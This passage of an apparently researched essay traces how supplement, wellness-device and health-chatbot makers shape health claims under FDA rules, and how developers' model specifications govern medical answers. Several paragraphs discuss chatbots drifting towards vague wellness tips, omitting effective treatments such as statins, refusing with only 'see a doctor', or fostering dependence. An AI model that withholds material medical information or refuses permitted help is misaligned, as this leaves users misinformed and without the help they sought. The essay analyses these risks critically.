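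More than half of the control group already believed in the benefit, so the label people saw accounted for only a small part of their belief. The effect came from people who did not take fish oil, whose belief that it prevents heart attacks rose from 43.3% to 56.0%. Regular users gave much the same answers whichever label they saw. Years of similar labels and advertisements may have already persuaded them, but the survey could not test that.

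The second survey used an invented supplement, "Viadin H", so that respondents would have no prior beliefs about it. About 40% of those who saw a heart-related label thought it would reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with 20% to 23% of those who saw a brain-related label. Roughly 34% of those who saw a brain-related label thought it would reduce the risk of dementia, compared with roughly 18% of those who saw a heart-related label. Every label carried a claim, so the figures compare one claim with another, not a claim with no claim.

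People in both samples were better educated and took more supplements than the country as a whole. Some also said that Viadin H would prevent cancer, which no label had suggested, so part of the sample was probably clicking at random. Random clicking would raise the percentages for every label without creating the differences between them. A more serious limit is that the surveys measured what people believed, not whether they would buy the pill or stop taking a statin.

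Neither survey varied the standard disclaimer, but the fish oil results hint that disclaimers in general may not work well. The label with the qualified claim carried FDA's required caveat in small type on the back, yet belief was still more than six points higher than with the control label. An earlier review by Kesselheim and colleagues, published in Health Affairs in 2015, similarly concluded, in the words of its title, that mandatory disclaimers on supplements "do not reliably communicate the intended issues". The standard disclaimer may still do some good, since the inspector general cites research in which people who saw no disclaimer tended to assume that FDA had reviewed the product.

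FDA is slightly relaxing the disclaimer requirement. Its regulation requires the disclaimer on every label panel that carries a structure/function claim. In *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), dated December 11, the agency said it does not intend to enforce this part of the regulation and will probably propose removing it. The agency acknowledged that it has "rarely, if ever" enforced this part. Sellers must still print the disclaimer somewhere on the label and link each claim to it, for example with an asterisk.

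The change matters mainly for lawsuits. In *CRN Applauds FDA Clarification on DSHEA Disclaimer After Years of Industry Advocacy* (2025), the Council for Responsible Nutrition complains of a recent rise in class actions over missing disclaimers on individual panels. In May 2026 the association petitioned FDA to issue a final rule directly. Its announcement, *CRN Files Citizen Petition Urging FDA to Clarify DSHEA Disclaimer Placement* (2026), presents a single boxed disclaimer as FDA's longstanding interpretation. FDA's letter describes this as an amendment, and the difference could matter to a company sued over its old labels.

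### Prevagen

The best-documented case of a seller retreating from one claim to the next is Prevagen, a memory pill that Quincy Bioscience launched in 2007. Its main ingredient is apoaequorin, a protein first isolated from a glowing jellyfish. The timeline *Prevagen*, compiled by Truth in Advertising, a consumer group that has campaigned against the company, begins with a 2012 warning letter from the FDA. The FDA objected that Quincy was marketing the pill as a drug, and some of the marketing at the time mentioned Alzheimer's disease.

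The company went on to advertise that Prevagen improves memory. Its main evidence was a placebo-controlled trial with more than 200 participants. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, reported in *Prevagen complaint suggests mindfulness about memory claims* (2017) that the people who took Prevagen did not improve significantly more than the placebo group on any of nine cognitive tasks. Quincy's researchers then divided the participants into smaller groups and reported improvements in some of them, but with enough subgroups, a few will show an improvement by chance.

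The FTC and New York's attorney general sued Quincy, the maker of Prevagen, in January 2017. By then the pill had brought in more than $165 million in sales, according to MedShadow's *The Regulatory Loopholes Behind Prevagen's Rise*. A judge dismissed the case that September, but an appeals court revived it in 2019. In 2024 a jury considered eight advertising statements and found that none had competent and reliable scientific evidence behind it, and that two, both about reducing memory problems associated with ageing, were materially misleading. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, in its *Memorandum and Judgment* (2024), ordered Quincy to stop using all eight.

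Those two statements concern memory problems of ordinary ageing, which FDA had moved into the category of permitted claims in 2000. The rule does not count these problems as a disease, so a seller could promise to reduce them without prior review, and the promise could still be unsupported. The rule sorts claims by subject and leaves their truth to later enforcement, which in this case took seven years from complaint to judgment.

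Quincy's advertisements now carry the slogan "for your brain". Truth in Advertising's legal director told MedShadow that this was "more of a cosmetic shift than a meaningful correction". The slogan would also be very hard to disprove, since it promises no particular effect. Over about twelve years, Quincy changed its message from Alzheimer's disease to memory to the brain in general, while the main ingredient stayed the same.

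The exemption explains only part of the retreat to vaguer claims. FDA's distinction between disease claims and exempt claims explains why a seller would stop mentioning Alzheimer's disease, but the later change followed an order under laws against deceptive advertising, which apply to every kind of product. Both bodies of law encourage vaguer claims, which are less likely to name a disease and easier to support.

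The court recorded no evidence that the pill or the statements had caused harm or economic injury, and it awarded no money. The attorney general is seeking penalties on appeal. Quincy argues that the court should not have banned the six statements that the jury did not find materially misleading. *Cognitive Dissonance II* (2026), an account by the law firm Mintz, describes the appeal hearing of February 26, 2026. The judges had not ruled by July.

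### Injuries and hidden drugs

Geller and colleagues estimated in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2015, using records from 63 hospitals, that supplements lead to about 23,000 emergency department visits a year in the United States. Weight-loss and energy products caused many of these visits, often for palpitations or chest pain. But more than half of American adults take a supplement, so the risk to any one user is small.

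Some of the danger comes from ingredients not listed on the label. Tucker and colleagues, in JAMA Network Open in 2018, counted 776 supplements in which the FDA had found unapproved drugs between 2007 and 2016. Nearly half were marketed for sexual enhancement and about two-fifths for weight loss. Secretly adding a drug is illegal whatever the seller claims, so these cases are better evidence about the lack of safety checks before sale than about the wording of claims.

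Hospital records also miss the harm that worried FDA most when it wrote the 2000 rule. The agency feared that people who trusted a supplement to treat or prevent a disease would delay seeing a doctor, skip cancer screening or give up an effective drug. If a patient takes fish oil instead of a statin and has a heart attack five years later, the hospital will not record it as a supplement injury. Most of the harm a chatbot could do is of this kind, because it cannot poison anyone.

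### The case for the exemption

The strongest argument for the 1994 Act is that sellers of useful, cheap products would make no health claims if every claim needed drug-style proof. Drug trials are expensive, and a company that proved a benefit for an ordinary vitamin could not stop competitors from selling the same vitamin. In the seller's-choice model, C would often exceed R. People would then have to learn about folic acid or vitamin D elsewhere.

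Many people who wrote to FDA about the proposed rule also argued that they should have access to truthful information and that adults should be responsible for their own health. *Pearson* gave this view some constitutional force. FDA replied that the Act allows anyone to make a true claim about disease if they first meet a standard of evidence and submit to review.

Both arguments work best for claims that inform people. "Calcium builds strong bones" is true and useful, and an approval process would add little to it. "Supports heart health" on a bottle of fish oil tells a shopper almost nothing, and the surveys suggest that shoppers take it to mean something that large trials contradict. Since most supplements do little harm, the defenders can reasonably answer that a misled shopper usually loses only the price of the bottle, but this assumes the shopper doesn't give up something better.

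### From labels to chatbot answers

The supplement record is mostly evidence about product drift. It shows how companies describe their products under a rule about wording, and makers of wellness apps are in the same position. Someone who reads "supports heart health" as a promise about heart attacks will probably read "helps you manage stress" as a promise about anxiety. Enforcement should also be difficult for apps, since FDA struggled to keep track of supplement claims even though the claims were short and fixed and companies were legally required to submit them.

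A chatbot's answers would be harder still for an outsider to audit. The inspector general's staff could buy 127 bottles and read the labels, knowing that other customers had received the same text. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and a small change in the question may change the advice. No company could notify FDA of every sentence within 30 days. But the company itself is in a better position than a pill maker, because it can search its records of conversations or put the same question to the model a thousand times. The obstacle for outsiders is getting access to this evidence, as it was with the supplement makers' files.

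Wording that is permitted on a label can also become treatment advice in a conversation. On a bottle, "help maintain healthy blood sugar levels" is meant for any shopper. If a user says they have diabetes and asks what to take, and a chatbot recommends a supplement with those same words, it is giving advice on treating diabetes. FDA's rule for labels already depends on context, but that context is the seller's own material. Applying the same principle to a chat would mean considering what the user typed as well.

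A chatbot, however, can give the specific caveat that matters to a user, whereas a label has room for only one standard disclaimer. It can ask which medicines the person takes, or explain that large trials of fish oil found no benefit for the heart. Tests of models' answers can show whether they do this.

The commercial motive differs as well. Quincy earned money when people believed Prevagen worked. The developer of a general-purpose assistant usually earns nothing if a user buys magnesium, so it has no direct reason to encourage false beliefs about it. Its reason to favour supplements, if it has one, would be that they seem a safer subject than drugs. It would gain a financial reason if it took advertising or commissions from supplement sellers.

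A supplement shop's own chatbot is much closer to a label. The inspector general's review counts the text on websites that sell supplements as labelling, so FDA could plausibly treat the bot's replies as labelling too. The provision on third-party literature would offer little protection, because a bot that summarises a study has not reprinted it in full, and one that links to the shop's own brand of garlic has not kept the literature separate from the product.

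Supplement marketing may also influence chatbots indirectly, through their training text. Sellers have spent three decades filling shops and websites with phrases such as "supports immune health". Language models learn from such text, so a model could learn to recommend supplements in these terms even if its developer had never thought about FDA. That would make the exemption and training text harder to separate as explanations for answer drift, because the 1994 exemption helped to produce the text. It would also weaken one of the proposed tests, since a model from a developer with no American business might show the same tendency after training on American supplement marketing.

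## How wellness devices and health chatbots are marketed

In July 2016, FDA finalised its first general wellness policy, which gave device makers an exemption much like the one for supplements. *Final FDA Guidance on Low Risk Wellness Products Adopts Novel Approach*, a note from the law firm Fish & Richardson, compares the policy on disease-related wellness claims to the rules for structure/function claims, and suggests reading the supplement regulations for hints about how FDA would apply it. The device policy is even looser, since sellers don't have to notify FDA of their claims.

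### Three versions of the policy

Under the 2016 policy, a company decided for itself whether its product qualified. In *FDA Finalizes General Wellness Guidance*, Newberger (2016) predicted that FDA would disagree with some of these decisions, and observed that the agency seemed unconcerned about inaccurate products as long as the seller made no disease claim. FDA gave a portable pulse-rate monitor for exercise and hiking as an example of a wellness sensor. Newberger presumed that a breathing-rate monitor would qualify too, but the guidance did not settle this.

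In December 2016 Congress removed some wellness software from the legal definition of a medical device, and in September 2019 FDA revised its guidance, mainly to reflect that change. In the guidance's examples, FDA replaced "mobile application" with "software function" and acknowledged that some products, such as software that plays relaxing music, were not devices. This changed the products' legal status but hardly affected what sellers could say about them.

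Neither version explained which body measurements could count as wellness, so FDA decided product by product. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), another law firm's note, recalls that the agency accepted blood oxygen monitors as wellness products. But it required clearance for blood pressure monitors, and even for continuous glucose monitors sold for wellness. (Clearance is FDA's permission to sell a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.)

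Under the January 2026 version, a sensor that does not pierce the skin may now estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose or heart rate variability and still count as a wellness product, if the output is solely for wellness uses. FDA expects makers to validate any values that mimic clinical ones, though their own testing can be enough. Makers must not claim clinical accuracy, and Covington points out that this makes it hard to tell buyers that the numbers are reliable.

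| Version | Main change | Examples of wellness sensors |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | First final policy | Pulse rate |
| September 2019 | Some software no longer a device | Largely unchanged |
| January 2026 | Conditions for non-invasive sensors | Pulse rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, lactate, haemoglobin |

One of FDA's new examples is a wearable that uses microneedles to estimate blood glucose, for people who want to see how food affects them. Its claims are acceptable, but it does not qualify for the wellness exemption because the needles pierce the skin. *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026), a trade-press report, mistakenly lists it among the products that qualify.

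FDA made these changes without first asking for public comment. According to Al-Faruque, Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, wanted to "let the market decide" as long as companies did not claim that their products were medical grade.

### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

The phrase "medical grade" came from a dispute with WHOOP, which sells a screenless fitness band by subscription. SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* explains that users of the band's Blood Pressure Insights feature calibrate it once with an ordinary cuff. The software then estimates their blood pressure each morning from heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow patterns during sleep.

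FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated July 14, told WHOOP that its blood pressure feature was a medical device on sale without authorisation. WHOOP had not claimed to diagnose anything, but FDA reasoned that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a product designed to estimate it is intended for diagnosis. FDA also cited a gauge that marked readings in green, yellow and orange, and WHOOP's statement that "higher blood pressure may be an indicator of poor sleep". In FDA's view, WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh the design, and evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension showed that the disclaimers did not work.

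In the letter, FDA also rejected the idea that the feature was low-risk, because a falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension, who might then delay treatment and suffer a stroke or heart attack. FDA treated wrong information as a hazard in itself, which it does not do in the examples in its wellness guidance. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that wrongly tells someone not to worry.

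WHOOP refused to switch off its blood pressure feature after an FDA warning, according to Bloomberg's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). In *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, the company replies that the feature is a wellness tool covered by the statutory exclusion and that members see disclaimers when they sign up and in the app. In September, FDA warned the public about all such products. Its *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025) states that blood pressure wearables fall outside the wellness policy because they are neither solely for wellness nor low-risk.

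Some lawyers thought FDA had abandoned its own test for intended use. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) argue in *Blood Pressure Rising* that intended use had long depended on the seller's claims, and that heart rate and blood oxygen are as closely associated with disease as blood pressure is. FDA has separate product codes for wellness oximeters, although the same oximeter needs clearance if its maker intends it for hospitals. Karow (2026), a medical device consultant, adds in the commentary *WHOOP, There It Is* that FDA's logic would turn bathroom scales into devices for diagnosing obesity.

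Karow is about as critical of WHOOP. The company had advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights", and it sold the blood pressure feature only in its most expensive subscription, alongside features that FDA had cleared. That subscription came with the WHOOP MG band, and Bloomberg reports that "MG" stands for "medical grade". In the seller's-choice model, WHOOP was trying to keep s close to 1 by letting buyers think of medicine while telling FDA that it sold wellness. WHOOP also had experience with regulation, since it already had clearance for its heart-rhythm feature. FDA also cleared a blood pressure monitor from Aktiia and a hypertension alert from Apple, which shows that the device route was open.

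FDA reversed its position less than four months after the September warning. Its January 2026 guidance includes the example of a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure, much like WHOOP's band. FDA says such a product qualifies if its blood pressure values are validated and no claim implies medical use. The agency did not explain what had changed since September about the danger of a false reading. Politics may have played a part. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had said in June 2025 that he wanted all Americans to use wearables, and Karow notes that WHOOP appealed to him directly.

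FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026) ended the case on June 17, citing the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labelling. WHOOP called those changes "purely visual" and said they did not interfere with the feature's benefits, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*. In January, Karow had found that WHOOP had removed the words "medical grade" and "clinical grade" but apparently little else.

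In this well-documented case of product drift, a company under regulatory pressure changed its product's description and appearance but kept what the product did. But FDA's policy also changed, so nobody can tell whether the visual changes would have satisfied the agency under the old one.

For AI, the more important part of the new guidance may be a sentence in which FDA allows wellness sensors to relate their readings to sleep, activity, stress or recovery. An AI coach could therefore connect a raised reading with poor sleep or a hard workout, but mentioning hypertension would risk the product's wellness status. This gives companies a direct incentive to leave out the medical explanation, which may be the one the user needs. Covington suggests that the revisions may also indirectly support an argument that AI tools using data from wellness wearables are wellness products too.

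### Mental health apps

Some makers of mental health apps have made medical claims openly. In a 2019 study in npj Digital Medicine, Larsen and colleagues examined the app-store descriptions of 73 leading apps for conditions such as depression and anxiety. Of these apps, 64% claimed to be effective at diagnosing a condition or at improving symptoms, mood or self-management, and only one cited published research. Some of those claims, such as improving mood, could count as wellness claims. Still, the study suggests that many sellers, like the supplement makers who wrote "herpes" on their labels, either did not know where wellness claims end and medical claims begin or did not expect FDA to enforce the distinction.

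Newer products based on generative AI seem to be marketed more carefully. Slingshot AI, which develops the chatbot Ash, told FDA that it aims to provide "general wellness by making mental health support more accessible", according to *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, an opinion article in Reason. Another chatbot, Wysa, responds to users' feelings but will not diagnose or try to treat any condition. *Wellness Applications*, guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), puts wellness chatbots and FDA-regulated clinical tools in separate categories. It acknowledges that some products in the wellness category are "marketed-only", with no evidence behind them.

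Common Sense Media's risk assessment *AI Mental Health Apps* reports that such apps often advertise clinical expertise and evidence-based therapeutic methods. As with WHOOP, the marketing sends a double message, suggesting therapy while promising only support.

Users may seek medical help from an app even if the app store lists it as a wellness product. In *The health risks of generative AI-based wellness apps*, De Freitas and Cohen (2024) argue that these apps occupy a regulatory grey area and that health regulators will never review most of them. They cite findings that some users turn to the apps with mental health problems or in a crisis, and that the apps sometimes respond in ways that increase the risk of harm.

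De Freitas and Cohen later proposed, in *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps* (2025), that the apps can foster extreme attachment and dependence. In one of De Freitas's studies, described in Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), users of AI companions said they felt closer to their companion than to a close human friend. A disease-based boundary would miss this danger because it can arise without the seller mentioning a disease.

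Woebot took the other route and sought FDA authorisation for a treatment product. Its therapy chatbot, one of the best known before ChatGPT, mostly used scripted replies. The company closed the app on June 30, 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting FDA's requirements for authorisation. She added that the arrival of large language models had made matters worse, because FDA had not worked out how to regulate them.

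In the seller's-choice model, C was too high for Woebot. But this explanation comes from one founder, and founders of failed companies have reasons to blame regulators. Woebot was also competing with free general-purpose chatbots that could converse far more naturally, which might have hurt it even if authorisation had cost nothing.

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice does not bind the agency, discussed the question on November 6, 2025. FDA had not yet authorised any mental health device based on generative AI. It asked the panel to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, and then how the risks would change if the chatbot were sold without a prescription or made diagnoses itself. These examples were all openly medical products, while the chatbots people were using were mostly not marketed as medical. According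 to the Congressional Research Service, the meeting raised questions about how to distinguish wellness products from the lower-risk devices that FDA leaves alone and the higher-risk devices it wants to regulate. The January 2026 guidance did not answer those questions for chatbots.

### ChatGPT Health and similar products

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, the day after FDA issued the new guidance. The product lets people connect their medical records and health apps to a separate part of ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a blog post by a physician, Lin, describes it as an invitation to upload records in return for personalised recommendations. A few days later Anthropic announced that users could also connect health records to its model Claude, which could summarise their medical history and explain test results in plain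 language. Anthropic said Claude would include disclaimers and direct people to professionals.

The promises and the disclaimers look odd side by side.

| Product | What it offers | What its maker says about medical use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Explains test results and prepares users for appointments, drawing on uploaded records | "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" | Petrie-Flom Center |
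| WHOOP Blood Pressure Insights | Daily estimates of blood pressure | Not for medical decisions | WHOOP |
| Wysa | Listens and responds to thoughts and emotions | Will not diagnose or attempt to treat | Reason |

*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a Petrie-Flom Center article by Harvard students Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, quotes OpenAI's statement that its product should "support, not replace, medical care".

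A leaflet can explain what a cholesterol test measures without diagnosing anyone, but ChatGPT Health has the user's own result and often their medical history. If the result is an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 8%, a useful explanation has to mention diabetes, because that figure is well above the usual threshold for diagnosing it. The user will reasonably take this as information about their own condition, whatever the announcement says about diagnosis.

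Test results are an awkward case under FDA's reading of the 2016 Act. The agency does not consider software a device if it only stores or displays laboratory results, but it still regulates software that analyses or interprets medical data. The separate exclusion for electronic patient records also does not cover software intended to interpret the records for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT Health interprets results only to educate people, which would again make intended use the central question.

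### The dispute over intended use

Martin and Peile argue that the disclaimer cannot settle the matter, because FDA may infer intent from a product's design and from how customers use it. People will predictably ask ChatGPT Health about a lingering cough or a worrying blemish to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor. Martin and Peile contend that if OpenAI does not build in guardrails to stop them, that omission is a deliberate design choice. They conclude that FDA should be obliged to act.

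The WHOOP warning letter is the closest precedent for this view. In it, FDA relied on the product's design and actual use and gave the disclaimers little weight. FDA later dropped the case, which weakens the precedent, but its closeout letter applies only to WHOOP's modified feature, and FDA did not retract its reasoning. Even if a chatbot is a device, FDA does not necessarily have to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review FDA's decisions not to enforce, and the wellness policy itself is largely a promise not to enforce.

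Defenders of the chatbots answer that a seller does not intend every use it can foresee. A kitchen-scale maker, for example, may know that some customers have eating disorders without selling a medical device for them. Karow similarly objects that FDA cited misuse of WHOOP without saying how many people were involved or how it knew. Karow warns that such evidence could make almost any fitness tracker a medical device. Defenders often cite 21 CFR 801.4, FDA's regulation on intended use, under which a seller's knowledge of medical use is not enough by itself to establish that the seller intends it.

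This general statement goes further than the regulation, which explicitly protects authorised or exempted devices that health care providers put to a new use. For a consumer chatbot that FDA has never reviewed, the company's knowledge of how people use it is one piece of evidence among several. That evidence would probably be weak if the company knew only that people asked a general assistant about their coughs. It is stronger when the company builds a separate health product, invites users to add their medical records and offers to explain test results.

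I would expect FDA to have a better case against ChatGPT Health than against ordinary ChatGPT, then, but not an easy one.

 

Whether claims or design determine a product's intended use affects a chatbot's answers as well as its label. If claims decide it, a company needs only a disclaimer, and its model can discuss medicines freely. If design decides it, the company has to show FDA that the product avoids medical advice, most obviously by training or instructing the model not to give it. The guardrails Martin and Peile want could therefore push models towards diet and sleep tips, which is what a critic of the wellness exemption would worry about. The company could instead seek authorisation, but Woebot's experience suggests that many would not.

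### What device rules could cost users

Reason argues that device rules would take useful help away from people who have few alternatives. Mental health chatbots are cheap and available at any hour, while therapists are scarce. Registering a device costs $11,423 a year, and the company must also prepare evidence before selling it and reports afterwards. The fee is trivial for OpenAI but not for a small start-up, and the evidence would probably cost either company much more.

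The article's evidence of benefit is hard to reconcile with its legal argument. It says these chatbots do not treat any condition, but it cites a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among users of Therabot, an experimental chatbot. Therabot's researchers had recruited people with clinically significant symptoms, so this was a test of treatment. The article also reports that 72% of people in a ten-week study of Ash became less lonely, but it mentions no comparison group, and some people would have become less lonely without Ash. If the chatbots work as well as Reason suggests, they are doing something close to treatment. Users would lose less from having them blocked if the benefits are smaller than that.

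That does not defeat the argument about access. A product can help with depression but, like vitamins, sell for too little to recover the cost of a trial. The argument is also stronger for modest uses. Lin, who is critical of ChatGPT Health, accepts that chatbots can help people understand medical jargon, summarise test results and prepare questions for a doctor. A rule that treated every such answer as a device function would leave many patients without an explanation of their test results.

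### Wording and motive

Companies' documents leave little doubt that many choose wellness wording. Their reasons are harder to establish, and the evidence varies by company.

There is good evidence that regulation affected how WHOOP marketed its product. The company cited the statutory exclusion in its defence and, according to FDA's closeout letter, changed the feature and its labelling in response to the warning. Darcy links FDA's requirements to Woebot's closure, but not to how the product was worded. For ChatGPT Health, there is only inference. Martin and Peile write that OpenAI "plausibly" meant to avoid the device definition, but they cite no internal document or statement that shows this.

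OpenAI may have had other reasons for its disclaimer. It might help in court against an injured user, or against a state regulator who accused the company of practising medicine without a licence. It may also be sincere, since a company that knows its model makes mistakes has good reason to tell people not to rely on it for a diagnosis. The launch date is also weak evidence of OpenAI's motive. One day was too short to design a product around the new guidance, but the statutory exclusion had been in force for nine years.

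Comparing the same company's wording across countries would be more informative. If a chatbot carries the same disclaimer in countries whose device law differs from America's, fear of FDA is probably not the main reason for it, unless the company wrote one text for every market. Researchers could also compare a company's web pages before and after a rule change, but they would need to save copies before the company revises them. Karow found that WHOOP had revised its pages after the January guidance and removed the original marketing language.

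## What developers tell their models to say about health

Developers use training and instructions to shape what their models tell someone with high cholesterol. The disclaimers in their marketing have no direct effect on those answers. Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) describes how the company wants its models to behave and includes sample answers, each marked as compliant or as a violation.

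### OpenAI's rule on regulated advice

On medical, legal and financial matters, OpenAI wants its models to give people information, but not "definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". It also wants them to add a short disclaimer, a suggestion to seek qualified help, or both.

In the medical example, a user gets dizzy and can't see after standing up quickly, and asks what is wrong. The approved answer explains that this is typically orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing. It lists common causes, including dehydration and certain medicines, suggests standing up slowly, and tells the user when to see a doctor. The answer marked as a violation is "You have orthostatic hypotension."

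Both answers name the condition, and the second is wrong because it is too certain. FDA's limits on wellness notices forbid naming a disease at all, so a company trying to keep its chatbot within those limits would be unlikely to choose the first answer as a model.

The example leans somewhat towards habits, since its only practical tip is to stand up slowly and it leaves treatment to the doctor. It mentions that medicines can cause the problem but includes no question about which ones the user takes. Standing up slowly is sensible first advice for this complaint, so the answer is not an example of answer drift. But a model trained on many such examples might learn that advice about habits is the safe part of any reply.

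OpenAI doesn't want its models to refuse either. If a user asks whether to buy a certain stock, a model breaks OpenAI's rules by replying only that it isn't a licensed adviser. By the same logic, a model would break them if it answered a question about statins only by telling the user to see a doctor.

OpenAI's current rule is looser than the rubric it published with GPT-4 in 2023, under which an answer failed if it gave a specific dose or told users what they "should" do. The current rule has no clause on doses, and its sample disclaimer begins "you should seek medical help if". However, OpenAI (2025) warned in an earlier version of the Model Spec, dated April 11, that the public text may not include every detail, so its graders may still penalise answers that give doses.

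### Medicines, supplements and diet

In the April version, OpenAI gives incorrect medication doses as an example of an "execution error", a mistake the model makes in a task it has understood. The proposed remedies include avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving people what they need to make their own decisions, none of which requires the model to avoid discussing doses.

OpenAI's Model Spec has stricter rules for mental health. The model is told not to diagnose or recommend specific treatments or medication, and to help the user feel heard rather than try to fix the problem. Under these rules, the model could not recommend an antidepressant, but it could suggest a walk or a breathing exercise unless it classified those as treatments. These rules are the Spec's closest parallel to FDA's distinction between treating anxiety and living well with it.

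Under another rule, the model should avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it were wrong, and offer a disclaimer and generally accepted precautions instead. Neither users nor developers can switch this rule off. It would plausibly cover advice about an insulin dose, but it would not cover advice about taking fish oil instead of a statin, because the harm from that takes years to appear. So, for safety reasons, one of the firmest rules restricts advice about medicines more than most wellness advice.

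OpenAI's rule on regulated advice doesn't mention supplements, diet or exercise. Its list of topics is only a set of examples, so the model has to judge whether a question about magnesium for sleep is medical. If the model decides it isn't, the disclaimer and the caution no longer apply. In practice, the model would then have more freedom in answering wellness questions, even though OpenAI never created a separate category for them.

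When OpenAI does address diet, it is more cautious than FDA, which treats weight management as an ordinary wellness subject. In one example, a user asks how to starve without other people noticing, and the approved reply declines and offers to discuss alternatives. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* calls for extra care with body image and disordered eating for users under 18. These rules reflect the likely harm rather than FDA's classification of the subject.

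Some general honesty rules would forbid answer drift. In the April version, OpenAI tells the model not to withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. A model that steered someone with high cholesterol towards oats and deliberately left out statins would break both rules.

But these are defaults, as is the rule on regulated advice, and a developer who builds a product on the model can override them. In another approved example, a shop's assistant follows instructions to steer customers towards the shop's own products. A supplement seller could presumably give its assistant similar instructions, within the limits of OpenAI's other policies.

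### The usage policies and the licensing line

OpenAI's usage policies govern what people may do with its models, not how the models should answer. After a revision on October 29, 2025, a rumour spread online that ChatGPT would no longer discuss medical or legal questions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that the revision was meant to unify the rules across products, and that earlier versions already contained a warning similar to the one in the revised policies. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of medical AI, said that ChatGPT was never a substitute for expert advice but could help people understand medical topics.

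OpenAI's usage policy bars "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* interprets such terms as a way to shift liability to users. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a note for businesses from the law firm Baker Donelson, recommends that companies not present or market AI tools as sources of regulated professional guidance. This comes close to recommending product drift, but it applies equally to legal and financial tools.

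Both the policy and the Spec limit advice according to whether it calls for a licensed professional. In the United States, the states mostly decide who needs a licence to practise medicine. OpenAI also applies the same rule to legal advice and stock tips, which FDA does not regulate. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have built the rule around the definition of a medical device.

FDA's influence is hard to isolate because licensing rules would produce much the same drift. Diagnosing illness and prescribing drugs require a licence, while almost anyone may recommend magnesium or an earlier bedtime. FDA and licensing rules draw the line differently in a few cases. Nobody needs a licence to suggest the packet dose of ibuprofen for a headache, but many states restrict who may provide individual nutrition therapy for diabetes. A model that had learned the licensing line should therefore suggest ibuprofen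 fairly freely and be careful about diabetes meal plans, while one that had learned FDA's line might be more careful about treating the headache than about food that helps someone live well with diabetes.

### The reasons OpenAI gives

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that fear of liability drives developers' guardrails on health, and that developers state this motive explicitly. It cites one of OpenAI's goals in the April version, which is to maintain its "license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm".

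That goal applies to the whole Spec, alongside empowering users and preventing serious harm, and OpenAI does not connect it specifically to medical advice. In its comment under the rule on regulated advice, OpenAI gives a simpler reason, that people should not rely solely on the model in such situations. Lawyers may still have influenced the wording, since legal and communications staff are among those who give input on the text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

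Chen and colleagues also point out that the guardrails are uneven, because they restrict diagnoses and treatment recommendations but let the model encourage further medical evaluation. This describes OpenAI's text better than a general drift towards wellness does, since the model is supposed to send the user to a doctor when the rule stops it from giving a definite answer.

Anthropic takes a similar position, according to Chen and colleagues' summary of a company announcement about healthcare. It designed Claude to add disclaimers suited to the context, acknowledge uncertainty and direct people to professionals for personal guidance. The summary does not distinguish between medicines and supplements.

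### Google's wellness coach

*A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail an experimental Fitbit chatbot built specifically for wellness, called Insights explorer. Nearly all of the paper's authors were at Google Research. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini models and answered questions about sleep, activity and heart rate. About 13,300 people used it between October 2024 and February 2025.

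Google did not intend the chatbot to give medical advice or to "diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease or condition". The same four verbs appear in the standard disclaimer on supplement bottles, and this is the clearest similarity to FDA's law in these developers' documents. But the wording describes the product's purpose, and the published grading questions don't penalise an answer for naming a disease. Some test questions were close to medicine, such as one about the symptoms of dehydration.

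Clinicians rated the extent and likelihood of harm if the user believed the answer and acted on it. The FDA largely omits this kind of harm from its wellness guidance. The clinicians also checked whether medical or scientific consensus supported or opposed each answer.

The second check may favour wellness advice by accident. Winslow and colleagues found that many wellness and fitness answers had no corresponding guideline, so the clinicians concentrated on statements that contradicted the consensus or were otherwise wrong. Clinicians can check a claim about a statin against detailed guidelines and mark it as an error, but they often can't do the same for a vague tip about recovery. If a developer rewarded answers for having few errors, the model could learn to give vague tips even without any involvement from FDA or lawyers.

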